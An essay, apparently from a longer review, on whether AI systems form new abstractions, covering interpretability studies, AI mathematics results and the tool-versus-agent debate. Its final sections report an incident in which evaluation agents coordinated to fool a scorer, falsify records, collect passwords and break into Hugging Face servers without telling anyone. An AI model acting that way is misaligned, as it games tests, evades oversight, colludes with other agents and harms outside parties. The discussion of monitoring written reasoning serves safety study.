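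In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) checked whether models apply a rule consistently. Their program generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best openly available model they tested, got at least one test grid right on 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten right on only 23 percent. It was good at finding the centre of things and poor at counting, ordering and judging whether things were the same.

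The drop from 93 to 23 percent suggests that the model had learned only rough versions of the rules, but careless errors could also explain it. A model that had exactly the right rule but made a mistake on one grid in ten would get all ten right only 35 percent of the time. Asking the model to state the rule in words, as Beger and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Looking inside the network

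Explanations in words may not describe what a model did, so some researchers examine its calculations directly. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied Meta's Llama3-70B on a very simple task. The model sees two examples of a pattern, such as "lamp river lamp" and "stone cat stone", then has to complete "cup moon". The answer is "cup", because the third word repeats the first. In other problems, the third word repeats the second. The words are random, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The model got 95 percent of the problems right.

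The researchers traced the solution to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text. A group in the early layers compares the words in each example and marks the last word as a repeat of the first or second, mostly discarding which word it was. A group in the middle layers uses those marks to predict which position the next word should repeat. A group in the late layers then looks up the word in that position.

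Two experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers copied the model's internal activity from a problem with one rule into a problem with the other. They arranged the examples so that the word at that point was the same in both and only its role differed. The model's output shifted towards the answer for the inserted rule. In the second, they switched off the heads they had identified, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off nearly all the other heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

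These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only reproduce common sequences of words. But they fit Ruthenis's account of the "vulpnftj" example well, because training built the heads, and the heads fill slots. The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the marks keep some trace of the original words.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, investigated when training produces such a mechanism. They trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of pattern, so they knew every example each network had seen. They then swapped the network's internal representation of one rule for the other and counted how often its answer changed to match. The network is relying on an abstract role if its answer always changes, and on something else if it never does.

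With 200 training examples, the swap almost never changed the answer, but with 100,000 it always did. Networks with a 50-word vocabulary scored 0 percent, while those with 500 or more words scored nearly 100 percent. At 100 words, networks that learned two rules scored 5 percent, and those that learned ten scored 95 percent. In another experiment, each word always played the same role during training. The networks did almost perfectly on similar problems, but those with a 100-word vocabulary failed on problems that reversed the roles.

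The network's design mattered much less. Even a basic network without attention heads developed abstract roles when its training data was varied enough.

In 2026, Ruthenis wrote that deep learning tends to acquire the shallowest abilities that fit its data. Li and Webb's results support this, but they also show that sufficiently varied data can rule out the shallow solution. Some of the networks with small vocabularies also developed abstract roles after much longer training, when they were already getting most answers right. A large language model might therefore have deep concepts in areas where its data was varied and shallow ones elsewhere, and a test in one area would be weak evidence about another.

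Mondorf and colleagues found signs of more elaborate concepts in Qwen3.5-27B. Its internal activity was more alike for puzzles that involved the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, even when the puzzles looked different. When the researchers compared one puzzle with two others, only one of which used the same operation, the matching puzzle was closer in the model's activity 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figure was still 72 percent when they compared puzzles that looked similar. They did not test whether altering the activity changed the model's answers, so they can't say whether the model uses these groupings.

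All these experiments concern abstractions that networks formed during training. To find one that formed later, researchers could give a model a long task, wait until it defined a concept in its notes, and look for a matching pattern in its internal activity when it used the term. They could then alter the pattern and see whether the model's reasoning changed as the definition predicts. If it did, that would show that the model reasons with the new concept as a unit instead of working through the definition each time. A negative result would be less informative, because the researchers might have looked in the wrong place.

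### Removing a subject from training

In a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, a commenter proposed a more direct test. Developers would train a large model on everything except one deep subject, such as general relativity, then give it a single textbook on that subject and let it study by any method. Finally, they would set it research tasks suitable for a competent graduate assistant. The commenter expected the model to manage routine work, such as looking up a method or carrying out a calculation, but to fail at the difficult part, finding the right way to set up a problem.

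This test controls the distance between the task and the training data much better than a new puzzle does. It is also fairer than asking a model to found a new science, because many graduate students learn general relativity but hardly anyone invents a theory like it. However, the textbook supplies the main concepts, so the test mainly measures how well a model learns abstractions from a description. The model would have to form its own abstractions only where a research task went beyond the book.

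General relativity would be hard to remove from the training data because it appears in books on astronomy, satellite navigation and geometry, and in a lot of science fiction. If the developers removed too little, the model could rely on what was left, but removing too much might also take out the mathematics and physics that students know before they open the textbook.

A good version would therefore need two comparisons. The first would give the same tasks to the same model without the textbook. If it succeeded, the developers had left too much of the subject in its training data. The second would give the tasks to a model trained with the subject included. If that model failed too, the tasks would be too hard for some other reason. The results would support Ruthenis if the fully trained model succeeded and the model with only the textbook failed, even with good notes and plenty of time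 to practise. If both succeeded, his claim that only more training can extend a model's abstractions would be very hard to defend, unless the model with the textbook had retrained itself on its own exercises.

Nobody can run this test on existing commercial models, and training a large one for it would be very expensive. Li and Webb's experiments apply the same principle on a tiny scale, by controlling everything the networks learned and then reversing it.

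A cheaper alternative is to train a model only on text from before a certain date and see whether it can reach a later discovery. Researchers have already trained some small models on old text, mostly to study the past. Training text that stopped in 1911 would cover special relativity and the geometry of curved spaces, but not general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If the model worked out general relativity without help, that would be very strong evidence that it could form new abstractions. The researchers would have to word their questions carefully, because asking whether gravity might be a curvature of space and time would give away the main idea. They would also have to remove modern introductions and footnotes from reprints of old books.

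Failure would mean much less, because far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model trains on, so the model would be weaker in every way. Almost no physicist of the time could have done what Einstein did, either. A fairer target would be an idea that more than one person reached independently, such as natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each worked out from evidence available to other naturalists.

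## What AI results in mathematics and science show

In December 2023, Ruthenis set a test that requires an AI to invent the mathematics it needs partway through a software project. He worried that an AI might seem to pass by succeeding in only one niche, or by applying existing mathematics to a new field and getting credit for novelty. So he required regular success in most fields, with little tailoring by people.

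Mathematicians and AI companies have mostly tested the middle of this project, solving a problem whose answer nobody knows. Many of their problems come from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed more than a thousand. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, replied that GPT-5 had only found published work that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

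Two AI systems solved an Erdős problem in January 2026, but their solution was much like earlier human work. The mathematician Terence Tao compared the result to the work of a clever student who has memorised everything for a test without understanding it deeply (The New York Times, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*). Later results are much harder to dismiss.

### Sixty-eight open problems

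Companies that announce a solution seldom disclose how many problems they tried, what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, settled all three in advance. From the 652 open problems on his website, Bloom chose 68 conjectures whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. The AI had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It worked without human help or internet access, though it could search 476,000 older mathematics papers. It had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

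GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets and different setups brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of over $220,000. Astra failed to solve 56 of the other conjectures after two to five attempts at each, 172 in all. By 29 October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68, according to the test's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

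One of Astra's two official solutions concerns the prime factors of sums. Take *n* different whole numbers, add every pair, and list the primes that divide at least one of the sums. In 1934, Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the list must contain at least about log *n* primes. Astra proved that it must contain at least about √*n*. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, that raises the proven minimum from about 14 primes to 1,000. Over several attempts, Astra found three different proofs of results like this, all using elementary methods.

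Its proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, one of the three later solutions, is short enough to outline. A graph is a set of points, with edges joining some pairs of them. A tree is a connected graph with no loops. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that if a graph has *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges, it contains every tree with *k* points (for any *k* up to *n*). For example, when *k* is 3, the graph has more than *n*/2 edges, so two of them must share a point, and they form the only tree with three points. Mathematicians had proved many other special cases, but not the whole conjecture.

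Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways. For each possible order of the graph's points, it counts the edges that end at the first point, then adds up these counts over all the orders. If the graph has *n* points and *m* edges, the total is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!, because each edge has two ends and each end comes first in (*n* − 1)! orders.

Next, choose a tree with *k* points. Each edge in the count runs from the first point to some later point in the row. Let *C* be the number of cases in which the stretch of the row between them, including both ends, contains a copy of the tree rooted at the first point. The proof shows by induction that the total is at most *C* + (*k* − 2)*n*!. If the graph contains no copy of the tree, *C* is zero, so

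2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!

Dividing both sides by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A graph with more edges must therefore contain the tree.

Counting the same thing in two ways is a standard method, and a student could understand the definition of *C*. But mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 60 years without finding this one. Defining *C*, like defining prime numbers, required picking a useful combination of familiar ideas from a vast number of useless ones. By the standard of library learning, *C* would be a good abstraction if it also shortened other proofs, but nobody knows yet whether it does.

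### The Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of them. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the speed can become infinite, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force acting on it is smooth.

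OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed the work. They gave different versions of the question to separate groups of agents, all running on an unreleased model, and set some easier problems too. After agents solved one of these, about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful findings and pass them between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents guided in this way exchanged 2.7 million messages and found the proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean.

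In 2023, Ruthenis argued that a random text generator could produce important proofs if trillions of people kept rerunning it and published only the outputs that made sense, but that the credit would belong to the people choosing. He expected discoveries made with language models to be similar, though with much better outputs to choose from. The comparison only partly fits this case, because OpenAI's staff chose which problem deserved more effort but did not pick a finished proof from many failed attempts. The agents wrote the proof, and a computer checked the Lean version.

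The main idea behind the proof seems to have come from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his doctoral adviser, Diego Córdoba. Most researchers were using computer simulations to find flows that might reach infinite speed, then proving that the simulation errors did not matter. Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that needed no computer. It combines infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, into a flow that reaches infinite speed. The prize problem requires the combined force to be smooth, but it might not be, even though each layer needs only a smooth force. The AI agents appear to have overcome this remaining obstacle.

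Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. If one person had invented the layered method and another had finished the proof, mathematicians would admire both but credit the first with the new concept. The final step was still hard, however, and the inventors of the method had been unable to complete it.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI models, including OpenAI's, to solve a related problem. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from their work. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw any of the work before publication, but could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

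After a proof passes a Lean check, people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem and that the published paper matches the Lean code. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* quotes the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink, who did not think anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean code do not correspond. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

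### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, arranged in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems. A typical result took as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that almost all of the results came from one agent given one prompt, which is a very different procedure from assigning 10,000 agents to a single proof.

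Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 results as full solutions, or about 6 percent of the problems the model tried. Only 21 percent are counterexamples. Most of the others are general proofs, which take more than finding one object that breaks a rule. Leech and colleagues think at least three of the results, if correct, are important enough for a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

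Complete Lean proofs accompany 42 percent of the results, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements match the original problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Corrections are normal in research mathematics. It matters more that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check how much help the model had with the rest. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI consulted about the release, had not endorsed the findings.

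On 26 October, OpenAI also claimed a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a rotating needle needs. It said it had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis too, a widely used assumption about how slow certain computations must be. OpenAI published both arguments, and its models had translated them into Lean within a day, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026). OpenAI is keeping private a third claimed proof, which covers the foundations of quantum physics in 1,147 pages, while five physicists assess it.

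### Whether the proofs contain new concepts

A proof can be correct and important without containing a new concept. In 2026, Ruthenis wrote that all mathematical results from AI so far appeared to be "conceptually stale". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested judging whether work is conceptually new by what readers go through to understand it. When mathematicians enter an unfamiliar field, they spend days or months confused and come out with new ways of thinking, and usually with new words. Byrnes thinks the best human work does this to every reader. He thinks AI proofs have not, because a mathematician with the right background can see at once what the model did.

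His description fits the result that first impressed many mathematicians. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured a limit. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the conjecture. Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI Just Solved a Problem That Stumped Mathematicians for 80 Years* explains that the model connected the geometry to algebraic number theory. The model used techniques that number theorists had already developed, so a number theorist would have had most of the necessary concepts. Bloom still includes the disproof among three AI solutions that he considers a watershed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the work has already inspired further developments. If other mathematicians keep using the connection, it will have served much of the purpose of a new concept.

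Byrnes's criterion is harder to apply to the newer results, since a proof can be hard to follow simply because it is badly written. One mathematician told a colleague that he would have thrown an October paper "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Buckmaster called one of his own AI-assisted papers "AI slop". A proof that is easy to follow can also contain a good new concept, since some good concepts, such as that of a prime number, take a student only a minute to understand. It would be fairer to apply the criterion to what experts still have to learn after somebody has rewritten the proof clearly.

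Bloom has started doing this for one of Astra's later solutions. The problem, which Erdős dated to 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of 2 have this property, and the largest of the first *n* powers is half of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Astra proved that it can fall below any fixed fraction if *n* is large enough. The proof constructs a sequence of matrices. While trying to understand it, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found that more natural. A person therefore supplied the familiar concept that made sense of the proof. This supports Byrnes, though Bloom considers another of Astra's proofs the most difficult of the five and expects that understanding it properly will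 take some time.

Ruthenis had argued in October 2025 that AI could automate formal mathematics without having new ideas. People can keep only a few concepts in mind at once and learn only so much in a lifetime, so they have to invent concepts to make a hard problem manageable. A language model can keep far more in its context and can draw on many obscure theorems, one of which may be the one required. He thought models could become very good at deciding whether a precisely stated theorem is true without being able to invent a subject such as information theory, which he considered a different kind of task.

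This is a reasonable explanation of the unit-distance result, and he proposed it months before the major results of 2026. It also makes his position harder to test. In March 2025, he had acknowledged that his other predictions might fail if AI solved mathematics. Once he thought that AI could solve mathematics by recombination, even impressive proofs were no longer strong evidence against his position.

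Ruthenis also suggested a use for automated mathematics that weakens the contrast between proving and inventing. Researchers who lack a good theory of a subject could propose many sets of definitions, ask an AI which theorems follow from each, and keep the set that produces the richest results. He called this finding a theory "semi-blindly". DreamCoder found its concepts in a similar way, by generating candidates and keeping those that shortened its solutions. If an AI can also propose the definitions, which is much easier than judging them, proving theorems with little effort could give it a way to form new concepts.

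Critics can also reply that most human research is recombination. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method. If such work doesn't count as conceptually novel, many good human papers are conceptually stale too. One reader of Ruthenis's note estimated that well over 90 percent of his own intellectual work was conceptually novel, but a standard loose enough to support that estimate would also count many AI proofs as novel.

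Blind comparison would be a better way to settle this. In the second round of the First Proof project, 30 expert referees judged both the correctness and the novelty of AI solutions to ten problems whose proofs mathematicians had found but not published. Seven of the problems received at least one passing solution. If organisers mixed human proofs in with the AI ones, they could find out whether experts rate human work as more novel when they don't know who wrote it.

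Another reader asked whether the Navier–Stokes result showed skill at long-term strategy, since thousands of agents had to keep working towards one goal. Ruthenis had doubted in 2023 that language models could stay on target while choosing new research topics or using their own findings. The agents clearly used their findings, but OpenAI's staff chose the topic and arranged for groups to share them. The result therefore counts against only part of his prediction. It is also better evidence of sustained effort than of concept formation, since a large team can stay on target with familiar concepts.

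A third reply is that small discoveries may add up to a new concept. One commenter thought the barrier between the two was "paper-thin". Models already make small discoveries as fast as they can write, he argued, but the discoveries enter the weights only when developers train the next model. If developers shortened that delay, concepts that now take many years of small steps might take far less time. The Navier–Stokes work included a short chain of such steps, in which agents used a solution that other agents had found earlier. But OpenAI has not said whether the later agents took a reusable concept from that solution or just a helpful calculation.

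### Research outside mathematics

A mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment, so success in mathematics may not carry over to the rest of science. In the 2023 discussion, a critic of Ruthenis pointed out that Google DeepMind had used AI to find 2.2 million new crystal structures. Ruthenis replied that an AI would have to complete the whole research cycle by itself. It would run into a problem, work out what it needed to know, design and carry out the research, apply the result and start again. People had designed the crystal search and would decide what to do with the crystals, so by his standard the AI was still a tool, however many structures it found.

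Kirgis and colleagues came closer to testing the whole cycle in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents succeeded at the part with clear checks and failed at the part that depended on expert judgement, much as METR's staff found when they asked models to design evaluations. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and a paper may be rejected for many reasons besides a lack of new concepts.

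That September, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, those findings may already have contained the main idea. The case cannot count as evidence of a new abstraction until somebody establishes what Claude added to what the group told it.

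### How much of the 2023 test AI has passed

AI systems have solved some unsolved problems correctly, without making up an answer or reusing the nearest known formula. The Lean proofs are strong evidence for this. Astra failed to solve most of the problems in Bloom's set, and OpenAI's newer model failed on most of the 4,000, but Ruthenis did not ask for success every time.

These mathematical results don't show that AI systems can recognise that a problem exists, because people chose all the problems. Choosing the problem can be a large part of the work. thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that after OpenAI announced ten results by Astra in August, other models proved at least one of them when people asked the same question, though knowing that a problem has a solution is a hint. However, an agent proving a conjecture has to find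 useful intermediate statements for itself. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that discovering these statements is often much harder than proving them. Agents have therefore divided at least some hard problems into smaller ones without help, as the test requires.

Ruthenis wanted a single job to produce working software built on new mathematics, and none of these results met that standard. The Bun port produced working software, while the mathematics came from the October release. An AI that can do each part when asked may still fail to switch between them when a job requires it.

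The results are now frequent and cover most areas of mathematics, so AI has come close to meeting the requirement of regular success in that subject, though not in most other fields. If OpenAI's account of its single prompts is accurate, the model also needed very little tailoring, but nobody outside the company can confirm this because OpenAI has published only ten of the prompts and has not released the model.

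There is least evidence for new concepts built on other new concepts, which matter most to Ruthenis. The October release could hardly have provided any across different problems, because an agent that starts with one prompt and stops after one result cannot reuse what it invented. Researchers could look for such layers within a single result by studying the Lean proofs, where every new definition has to be written out. They could pick out the definitions that the model introduced and measure how much each one shortens the rest of the proof, as DreamCoder does when it extends its library. They could then give the most useful definitions to the same model as notes, set it new problems in the same area, and see whether it solves more of them and builds further definitions on the old ones.

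## Whether a system without new abstractions is only a tool

So many copies of Claude worked on the Bun port at once that Sumner could not approve each step. According to premise 3, such a system is still a tool, without goals of its own, if it cannot form new abstractions. Whether that is true depends on what "tool" means, and people have used the word in several ways.

### Tools, agents and services

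In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the Singularity Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of AI, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions, in which both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then reports that action to a person, with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his main example, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but leaves the driving to him.

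Suppose someone asks for a way to prevent human suffering, and the software finds that either killing everyone or curing every disease would work. A tool would list both plans, and the user could reject the first, whereas an agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher.

Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents by who carries out a plan, regardless of which concepts the planner uses or whether it can form new ones. A system with a fixed set of concepts could therefore be either a tool or an agent.

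Holden Karnofsky thought that a tool version of AGI was possible and should be the default expectation. Yudkowsky replied that building one would be difficult and that developers would not obviously choose to. The writer Gwern Branwen later argued that they would have strong reasons not to. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* quotes Branwen's thesis that AIs that only compute, and leave the acting to people, will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than AIs that act for themselves. A person who approves every step slows the work down, so a company that removes the person gains an advantage. An agent can also choose what to look up or try next, and learn from the result. Turning a tool into an agent can be simple, because a short program can carry out each action the tool recommends and report back what happened.

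In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler instead described AI developing as a growing collection of services. Each would do a bounded task, such as translating documents or designing chips, with limited time and resources. Together they could do everything people expect of a general intelligence, including developing new services, without any single system that pursues long-range goals. Drexler also distinguished learning from competence, since developers can finish training a service before they put it to work. Such a service is close to a fixed-repertoire system. But people set its limits by defining its task and restricting its resources, and they can remove those limits without teaching it any new concepts.

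The first popular chatbots resembled Karnofsky's tools because they answered a question and stopped. Within a few years, companies were selling agents that connected similar models to files, web browsers and other programs, much as Branwen expected.

### Ruthenis's argument and its converse

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis argues that nobody could build a general intelligence without goals. He thinks it can work towards any objective, so its goal need not be fixed, but it must always have one. His reason is that a mind needs a standard of usefulness to search its knowledge for something useful, and an aim to work out rules of thumb for an unfamiliar situation. He compares reasoning without an objective to running a search on an empty string.

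This argument doesn't establish that the system would have lasting goals. A user could supply the objective with each request, and the system might keep no goal afterwards. DreamCoder forms new concepts to shorten its programs, but nobody worries that it will pursue that objective outside the computer. To get from momentary objectives to lasting goals, Ruthenis also predicts that a general intelligence will reflect on the impulses training gave it and derive values from them, as people do in moral philosophy, with results that are hard to foresee.

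Even if he is right about all of this, premise 3 doesn't follow, because a system without general intelligence may still have goals, just as an animal that isn't a whale may still be a mammal.

A chess engine such as Stockfish shows that a system can pursue a goal with fixed concepts. A typical engine looks some number of moves ahead, scores the resulting positions, and chooses the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's strongest replies. If the opponent blocks one attack, the engine starts another. Ruthenis describes general intelligence partly as the ability to adapt to changes while staying aimed at a goal, and the engine does this within chess.

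A chess engine is harmless because its concepts cover only the board. It can't try to stop someone from switching it off, because it has no way to represent the switch. A language model's training gives it concepts of switches, passwords, budgets and persuasion. By premise 2, a system that can't form new abstractions can still be widely competent, so it may lack the narrowness that makes a chess engine safe.

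Ruthenis's remaining support for premise 3 is his claim that language models respond with trained reflexes and don't search for actions that would bring about an outcome. This claim is about what one kind of training produces, and evidence about models' behaviour can count against it.

### Four properties of a tool

Someone who calls an AI system "only a tool" may have any of these properties in mind:

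- It forms no new concepts.
- It pursues no goal across many steps.
- It does no hidden planning, so any plan it follows appears somewhere that people can read it.
- It takes no action that a person did not request.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. A spam filter removes messages without being asked about each one, but it doesn't plan. A chess engine pursues a goal throughout a game, but only after someone starts the game. A team that writes all its plans on a whiteboard can pursue a goal for years without hidden planning.

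The properties also protect people in different ways. A system that pursues no long-range goals will not work around an obstacle that stops it. If people can read a system's plans, they have a chance to stop it. If a system acts only on request, people can at least refuse to ask. Being unable to form new concepts protects people only by making the system less capable.

### Planning only in writing

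In a comment on Ruthenis's December 2023 essay, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, described how AI agents could have goals without hidden planning. He distinguished the single calculation that produces a model's next piece of text from the longer reasoning a model can do by writing and rereading its own words. He gave a chance of around 15 percent that AI would automate research while the single calculation remained too weak for any serious planning. In that case, the agents would plan in ordinary written language. If they also hid no coded messages in the text, people could read their plans, and most scenarios in which an AI secretly schemes against its makers would not apply.

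Ruthenis answered that the idea of a system able to automate all research but unable to reason about consequences was incoherent. He accepted that language models reasoning in writing could conceivably have transformative effects, but he expected that turning them into general intelligences this way would need so much computing power that a new design would reach AGI first. He called this a hunch, based partly on the repeated failures of AutoGPT, an early program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. Greenblatt basically agreed that such a system was incoherent, but replied that in his example the agent as a whole did reason about consequences and only the single calculation could not. Another reader expected programs like AutoGPT to do much better once companies spent billions of dollars on them, and the Bun port suggests that this reader was right.

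Greenblatt's case also weakens the contrast between reflexes and goals. Suppose training gives a model separate habits of writing a plan when it receives a task, doing the next item on the plan, and revising the plan when an item fails. Each habit might be a reflex in Ruthenis's sense and use only familiar concepts. But the plan stays in the context from step to step, so the system as a whole keeps working towards the same goal.

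Readable plans protect people only if they are complete and someone reads them. One commenter thought developers were not on course to ensure that a model's written reasoning faithfully reflected what the model was doing.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data as proof of success. The instructions ruled out other methods. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, and had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products.

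Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test's creators estimate that for 30 to 40 percent of the programs, the specified weakness is not enough to get the data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. Ninety-three percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

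*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared software service and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they took control of some servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model ran about 95 percent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. Two METR researchers and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident.

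Within hours of the first messages, agents had worked out how to calculate the data that every task required. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they got the data. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They used an AI system to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as hoping to learn about the scorer or gain access to it, 89 as hoping to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more. Both describe the agents as trying to pass a test, and neither suggests that the agents wanted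 to harm Hugging Face.

This evidence about motives has limits because an agent's written reasons may be incomplete, and because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the records. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. The basic events are much better established, because OpenAI's investigation also describes them.

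The agents clearly pursued a goal across many steps. One agent received notes from another that had the same task and was running out of resources, then coordinated hundreds of agents to look for ways to fool the scorer. Some tried to replace the programs they were supposed to break into, some to falsify the records of their own actions, and others to interfere with the scoring. When these efforts fell short, most of the active agents turned to Hugging Face. Some gave up their own chance of passing so they could run experiments for the group.

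Their goals also shifted. Some agents stopped considering what would help with their own task and began collecting passwords and other access that might be useful to the group. One wrote that they had "diverged" from the original challenge. A system that chooses its own means can do as much damage with a goal it was given as with one of its own. This holds even if someone objects that the agents' goals were not their own because OpenAI had asked them to pass the test.

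The agents wrote down most of the planning that investigators found, as in Greenblatt's case. OpenAI had monitoring programs that could read such reasoning but had not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That supports Greenblatt's view that readable plans give people a chance to intervene, although investigators could not have seen any plans the agents did not write down.

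The agents sometimes acted dishonestly even though their reasoning was readable. About 7 percent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified commands, all of which were apparently small trials. The agents often wrote about fooling the scorer or automatic security checks, but rarely about fooling people. None of them told a person what was happening, and at most six considered doing so.

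### Whether the attack needed new concepts

The agents developed a vocabulary as they worked. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen the calculated answer to its task, because they expected the scorer to notice and disqualify it. They warned newcomers not to look at the answers, encouraged poisoned agents to volunteer for risky experiments, and searched for ways to erase the evidence. The scorer never checked, but the concept still shortened their messages and guided their decisions. Agents kept it in shared messages and passed it on, much as the accounting model in the earlier example saved its definition of an orphaned payment.

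The agents also developed ways of working together. One agent set up a private mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time the practice spread. They adopted rules for claiming a job, pausing work and vetoing a plan, and some began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them.

"Poisoned" could reasonably count as a new abstraction by the library-learning standard. Ruthenis could reply that it is the ordinary idea of tainted evidence with new details filled in. Mailboxes, vetoes and signatures are even more familiar ideas, though the agents had to adapt them to an unusual way of communicating.

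No step of the attack clearly required a new concept. Noticing other agents, sharing discoveries, dividing up work and looking for weak points are all things people have described many times. Some of the security flaws were previously unknown, but finding a new flaw of a familiar kind doesn't require a new concept, just as writing a new essay on the gold standard doesn't. However, neither investigation tried to settle whether the attack required new concepts, and the agents might have been less effective without the terms they coined.

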